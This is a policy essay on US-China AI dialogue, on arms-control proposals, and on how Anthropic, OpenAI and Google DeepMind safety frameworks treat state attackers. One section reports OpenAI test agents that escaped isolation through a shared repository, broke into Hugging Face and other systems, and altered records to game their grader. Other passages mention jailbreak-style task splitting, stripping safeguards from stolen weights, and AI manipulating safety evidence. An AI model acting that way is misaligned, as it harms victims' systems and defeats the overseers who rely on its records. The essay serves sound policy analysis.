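Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will push states towards transparency and verification. The United States and China have so far agreed to much less.

After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks before the summit, but that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, said that dialogue must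 not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Rediff (2026). He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. VOA reports that the agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

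An unwritten understanding can still matter if both leaders repeat it to their generals. But nobody has defined "involved" or "major", and a person who approves a hundred targets an hour is involved in some sense. In February the Pentagon had refused to accept Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, so whether its contracts or orders have changed since Shenzhen is worth knowing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or widen a war are still lacking. Officials would need them to decide where a human decision matters most.

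### Stricter limits on paper

Researchers at MIRI published a far stricter draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. At typical utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit. Moonshot trained its open model Kimi K2.5 with nearly six times as much compute as the treaty would allow.

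The plan in *AI 2040* is less severe, because it lets countries go on building data centres while they delay superintelligence.

| Arrangement | What it asks of both countries | How anyone would check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | To exchange views and report some incidents | No method announced | Announced by the White House |
| Shenzhen understanding | To keep people involved in military decisions | No method announced | Described by Bessent, in no written statement |
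| *AI 2040* | To delay superintelligence and publish AI research | Tracking chips and reading each other's research | A recommendation in a scenario |
| MIRI's draft treaty | To stop large training runs and dangerous research | Tracking chips, inspecting their use, monitoring researchers | A draft that no government has adopted |

The New Indian Express describes four levels in Amodei's proposals for China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, the way satellites could count missiles. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not detect them from a distance. By that standard, governments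 should start with limits on large computing clusters and add a speed limit only when they have a way to measure self-improvement.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any moratorium would hold without force behind it, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. Some supporters of a treaty agree that force would be needed. MIRI cites an earlier proposal under which signatories would be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter" in a country outside the agreement. A strict treaty would therefore need much the same surveillance and credible threats as MAIM. The treaty's advantage is that every state would know in advance what was forbidden and could invite inspectors to confirm that it was complying.

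### When nobody ordered the attack

The incident channel is useful even if the two countries never agree on limits, because a company's AI agents, unlike spies and saboteurs acting on orders, can now break into a foreign system without any person deciding they should.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's ability to exploit software flaws. The agents in the test were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they began to communicate through a software repository that their test environments shared, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. They then worked together to break into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, and tried to trick the program that graded them by altering the records of what they had done. METR investigated the case and counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. It concluded that they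 seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the grading worked.

Hugging Face could not have known any of this at first. It saw a large, coordinated intrusion of the kind a state's cyber service might also produce. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI first identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, according to its technical report. METR published its findings on 26 August.

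Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory or a ministry in Beijing. For about a week, Chinese officials would have had evidence of an attack from American computers and no explanation. The White House could not have given them one, because OpenAI itself didn't know. China's security minister already calls American models weapons, and a government that believed in MAIM would have seen the break-in as the start of sabotage. If China had retaliated in kind, Washington would have seen the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

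OpenAI's agents entered government systems that summer. Parrack lists a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics and a New South Wales parks app among their targets, and says that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Australia, as an American ally, could treat the intrusions as a company's failure, but a rival government would be less inclined to do so. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that a comparable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

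A hotline will not help much unless developers detect their agents' escapes within hours and tell the government immediately, including when the victim is in China. A state caught spying would also call it an accident, so a denial alone proves nothing. American officials would need to show records of what the agents did, help shut them down and perhaps let an investigator whom both sides trust examine the evidence. Some companies will resist, because the records may expose trade secrets or weaknesses in their models.

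The American and Chinese governments could rehearse how they would respond to AI agents from the other country before a real incident. An American laboratory and a Chinese one could each release harmless agents into a test network in the other country without warning the officials who answer the calls. The exercise would show how long each side took to identify the source, and whether the other believed the explanation.

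## How threat models treat states and which assumptions change

AI developers publish their plans for preventing harm in safety frameworks. These describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous and how the developer would protect it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve. In the three best known, most of the attackers described are much weaker than a state.

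### Where states appear

Those three are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The table lists each company's terms for the people it worries about.

| Developer | Users of its models | Thieves of its weights | Builders of rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", "a well-resourced team" and, at the top threshold, teams "backed by top-tier states" | The same groups | "Competitors", with no mention of state programmes |
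| OpenAI | "Novice" actors, experts, terrorists, professional hackers | "External and internal adversaries" | Other frontier developers |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" in biology | "Well-resourced state actors" might want a model that is good at hacking | Other frontier developers |

Anthropic goes furthest, recommending that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers show that even users backed by a leading state could not do much more harm by using a model or stealing it. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Anthropic also suggests security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". That level isn't meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operation, so the suggested defence is weaker than the attacker Anthropic names. The company's own plan includes research into protection against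 the world's best-resourced attackers.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That May, it excluded insiders working for a foreign state from the attackers its main security standard had to stop. The current policy mentions the March threshold only in its list of past changes. The nearest replacement concerns a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities.

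Google DeepMind considers state attackers but mostly decides against planning for them. It accepts that states might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but judges stronger security "likely not warranted" because defenders can adapt and it would slow innovation. It recommends SL2 with added protections against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, and SL4 only for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

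OpenAI's framework ties its first biological threshold to terrorism "by non-state actors" and never names a state as an attacker. The text dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August 2026. OpenAI's newer companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law, and measures help with hacking by what "small organizations" gain. It also notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which leaves the weapon most closely associated with states to government experts.

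The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats states mainly as users of AI, and lists state-associated attackers among those already using it in cyber operations. The report sorts risks by the kind of harm rather than by who causes it, so it has no separate threat model for a state that builds its own system.

### A dangerous model below the threshold

Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 shows why the choice of attacker matters. The company wrote that, without its safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

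The two judgements are compatible because a model can save a good team months of work without replacing its best scientist, and the threshold is about replacement. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon would also have to be capable of harm on the scale of covid or worse.

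A state that already employs such a scientist doesn't need a replacement, so the finding of significant uplift matters more to it than whether the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold, for known weapons, still calls for filters and access controls, but a state that stole the model could remove the filters.

### The attacker lacks expertise

States certainly employ trained weapons scientists and hackers, though the evidence on how much AI helps them is still weak.

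Some of OpenAI's definitions make state uplift easy to miss. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at that scale and cost with the tools of 2021. States could already make many dangerous weapons in 2021, so using AI to make them meets this test only if the model makes an attack larger or cheaper. In OpenAI's newer document, a biological model that "lowers barriers to experts" belongs in the lowest of three tiers. The second tier concerns novices, and the third includes experts only if the model helps them develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model that let experts produce a known agent in one-third of the time has no obvious place in these tiers.

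Filters that withhold textbook knowledge offer little protection against a state. Testing what a model can do without its safeguards is still useful, as long as experts take part. OpenAI already tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, to estimate what a capable adversary could get out of them.

### Access runs through the developer

OpenAI describes three ways to stop a malicious user: the model refuses, monitors catch the misuse, or the company gives access only to people it trusts. All three work only if the company runs the model. A state can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model or stealing a closed one, or it can become a trusted customer.

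The evidence is strongest for states downloading open models, because Chinese military purchasing notices name the models the military wants. Contracts between developers and the Pentagon are also on the public record. No public case proves that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, though people inside the laboratories have claimed that this has happened.

Identity checks cannot stop someone from using a downloaded copy of a model, and a defence ministry would pass them because its stated identity is genuine. Protecting the weights and deciding whether to publish them therefore become more important. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a model if other developers protect similar models no better. That is reasonable for one company, because a thief could steal a similar model from another developer. But if every developer follows the same rule, the least careful one sets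 the level of protection for all of them. Google DeepMind acknowledges this problem and says its recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them.

### The developer's safeguards stay in place

The case against this assumption is the strongest of the seven. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards", and it warns in its current framework that a leak may let attackers remove any safeguard the developer trained into the model. A government can easily afford the computing power needed to remove them.

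Some protections would take a thief longer to undo than refusals. OpenAI lists methods that remove dangerous knowledge from the training data or from the trained model. Someone who steals such a model has to put the knowledge back, which takes data and skill as well as computing. Needing all three could stop a criminal group, but a state weapons laboratory has its own data and may know more about the subject than the developer removed.

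A developer can also agree to remove safeguards. For example, only a contract limited how US agencies could use Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for them. An evaluation of the commercial product therefore may not apply to the version a government uses.

### Someone can see the misuse and close the account

Developers have caught state-linked users several times. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 and later the operators who compiled dossiers on religious groups. Monitoring is therefore useful even against states, as long as they use the developer's service. Detection isn't always quick, and the second group had been using Claude for about eight months before Anthropic caught it.

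These cases are a biased sample. A developer can report only what happens on its own machines, so an intelligence service that runs DeepSeek's model on an isolated network never appears in an AI company's threat report. An increase in reported cases might mean that states are using AI more or that developers are looking harder, while a decrease could mean that the most careful services have moved to running their own copies of models.

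Closing an account also does less to stop an organisation than an individual. OpenAI wants identity checks strong enough to stop a banned user from creating new accounts in bulk, but an intelligence service can produce convincing documents and front companies. The most reliable evidence then comes from the victims. A bank's intrusion alarms work the same way whether the attacker uses ChatGPT or a private model, and its staff can warn other banks about what they find.

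### The public knows which models are strongest

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told the public about the possible dangers of Astra, then an unreleased model, within a day of concluding that it could not rule them out. Software companies got several weeks' warning. The disclosure was voluntary, and a state programme would probably keep such a finding secret.

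Secrecy would also undermine developers' promises that depend on their competitors' progress. Anthropic says that if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A secret state programme could therefore make Anthropic slow down when it was not ahead, and a false rumour of one could release it from the promise. An intelligence agency might know the truth, but Anthropic would have trouble explaining its decision to the public if the evidence was classified.

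There is good evidence that developers keep strong models in-house for months, so public rankings of models are already out of date. There is no public evidence that any state has a secret model ahead of the leading companies' best. Counts of chips and large data centres still help put an upper limit on how far ahead a hidden programme could be, but comparisons of released models do not.

### Outsiders can test for loss of control

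OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test Astra's hacking abilities before releasing it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Such outside scrutiny is voluntary and patchy even at companies. A review of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

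Classification could remove the limited scrutiny that exists. Anthropic promises an outside review when the public version of a report on a highly capable model omits important information. The reviewers see everything except what the law forbids the company to share. That exception should rarely matter for a commercial model, but for one trained in a classified programme it could cover the training data, the tasks and any accidents, so the report the reviewers receive might lack the relevant information.

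Outside checks matter more as AI takes over research. Anthropic warns that its AI systems might eventually do much of the analysis behind its safety reports and might be able to manipulate the evidence. A second team with its own tools could catch the manipulation, but a small, secret team that depends on one model for both its research and its safety checks would struggle to notice it.

The evidence that secrecy limits outside testing is very good, because it follows from how classification works. Whether state programmes would have more accidents is unknown, and their restricted networks might contain a misbehaving system better than a company's networks do. Internal monitoring and rules for stopping a training run can work in secret, but they take resources. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin, and a director who thinks a rival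 is weeks behind may decide to use that computing for training instead.

### The government is the defender

Governments appear in the frameworks mostly as partners. OpenAI would consult US officials about nuclear risks, and Google DeepMind would tell the "appropriate government authorities" about a model that posed a serious, unmitigated danger. Anthropic wants to tell policymakers about specific ways someone could use AI to make a novel weapon and offer ideas for detecting it early.

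Treating governments as defenders makes sense against terrorists, because only a government can arrest them or stockpile vaccines. But an agency such as the NSA, which both tests models and attacks foreign networks, may see a warning about a model's hacking skill as a reason to acquire the model. There is strong evidence that governments are attackers as well as defenders. The further worry that leaders could use AI to escape domestic checks on their power is based on scenarios and historical comparison.

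Of the protections in the three frameworks, Anthropic's rules on insiders come closest to addressing misuse by a government. At its top threshold, the policy calls for controls that would stop even the company's chief executive from misusing a model. These controls apply to employees and contractors, but the policy has no equivalent for a government customer or for an official who can compel the company to cooperate. Warning only one agency about a software vulnerability is a weaker safeguard if that agency might exploit it. Also warning a testing office with no offensive role, the software's makers and legislators from several parties at the same time would make the vulnerability harder to keep secret.

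### One model in three settings

Astra is a good example because its abilities would interest any cyber service. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the three hypothetical settings below, a state's cyber unit wants to use Astra against a foreign electricity company.

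With commercial access, the unit has to get past OpenAI's refusals and account checks. It might pose as a security firm, as the hackers did in 2025, and split the attack into harmless-looking tasks. OpenAI, an American company, learns something about the unit's methods or target from every request, and it can close the accounts and warn the victim. The unit may therefore decide the help is not worth the exposure.

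If the unit has its own copy, it can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without sending anything to OpenAI. It still needs chips, and its copy does not improve when OpenAI releases a successor. How the unit got the copy also matters to the electricity company. If OpenAI published the weights, the company's defenders could run the same model on their own systems and fix the flaws it finds. If the unit stole the weights and nobody noticed, the defenders would not know they needed to hurry.

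Inside a classified programme, the developers could help the unit. They might train the model on secret data about the target's equipment and supply a better version every few months. The unit is most capable in this setting of the three, but it may also face more rules than in the second. Lawyers might have to approve the target, and inspectors could read the logs.

| Safeguard | Commercial access | Stolen or open-weight copy | Classified programme |
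|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | In place, though users can sometimes get round them | The holder can remove them | Only those the programme wants |
| Account checks and bans | In place | None | The programme decides who has access |
| Logs of what users do | The developer has them | Only the holder has them | Insiders have them, and inspectors if the law lets them |
| Protection of the weights | Prevents a move to the second setting | Too late | Strong against outsiders, if well run |
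| Outside safety tests | Possible before and after release | Possible on a published model, but not on the holder's modified version | Only by people with clearance |
| Well-defended targets | Work | Work | Work |

The model might also exceed its orders, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. In the first setting, the developer might notice that an agent has moved on to a second company. In the second, only the people who removed the safeguards could notice, and they might not understand the model well. A classified programme could have excellent monitoring, but if it failed, the government would have to choose between warning the victim and keeping its operation secret.

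Only the last row of the table is the same in all three settings. The electricity company can install updates, separate its control systems from the internet and practise running them by hand, without knowing who might attack it or which AI model they might use.

### Should developers plan for states at all?

One objection is that this asks too much of companies. A developer can't reliably stop a leading state's top-priority operation, and trying could divert money and staff from threats it can stop, such as a terrorist with a jailbreak. Strict security also slows research, and a company that accepts the delay alone may fall behind less careful rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic gave this as its reason for loosening its commitments in February 2026.

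Anthropic had a more specific reason for excluding state-compromised insiders in 2025. Its biological threat model at the time involved large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. A jailbreak that spread online was much more likely to cause this than a theft, since a state that steals a model usually wants to keep it to itself. The exclusion was therefore defensible for that threat.

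The objection is much harder to defend for models that speed up cyber operations or AI research, since a single state with one copy could do a great deal with either. It also treats all states as equally capable and determined. Security that stops only states' ordinary operations still prevents many thefts.

Against the strongest states, security can buy time. If a state has a chance $h$ of stealing a model's weights in any one month, the chance that they are still safe after $n$ months is

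$$P = (1-h)^{n}$$

Suppose that better security cuts $h$ from 10 to 2 per cent (both figures are invented). The chance that the weights stay safe for seven months, about China's average lag, then rises from 48 to 87 per cent. After that time the state would probably have an equally good model of its own, so a theft would gain it little. Security can therefore be worth paying for even if it would eventually fail, though a developer has to start again with each new model.

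The delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. OpenAI promises to contribute to better cyber defence and pandemic preparedness when its models become dangerous, and these measures help against states, criminals and runaway AI systems. Google DeepMind cites society's ability to adapt in deciding against stronger security for models that can hack. That argument is fairly good for software, because a company can install a fix within hours of learning about a flaw. But it assumes that defenders know they are in danger, and a secret theft gives them no warning.

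The argument is weaker in biology. Google DeepMind itself says that defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, and a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute even in an emergency. This leaves less room to adapt, so keeping the most dangerous biological models away from states matters more, even though states may need the help less than a terrorist would.

Societal defences also protect people better from a foreign government than from their own. A hospital can secure its computers against foreign hackers, but it can't easily refuse a legal order to hand over its records. Only courts, legislatures and officials willing to refuse can do much to stop such orders.

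A company can't defend itself against a leading state without help, so its threat model should say where its responsibility ends rather than leave states out. For each dangerous capability, a developer could name the highest of RAND's security levels it expects to meet and the government agency, if any, that has agreed to help with attackers too capable for that level to stop. If no agency has agreed, the public would at least know that no one is responsible for defending against those attackers.
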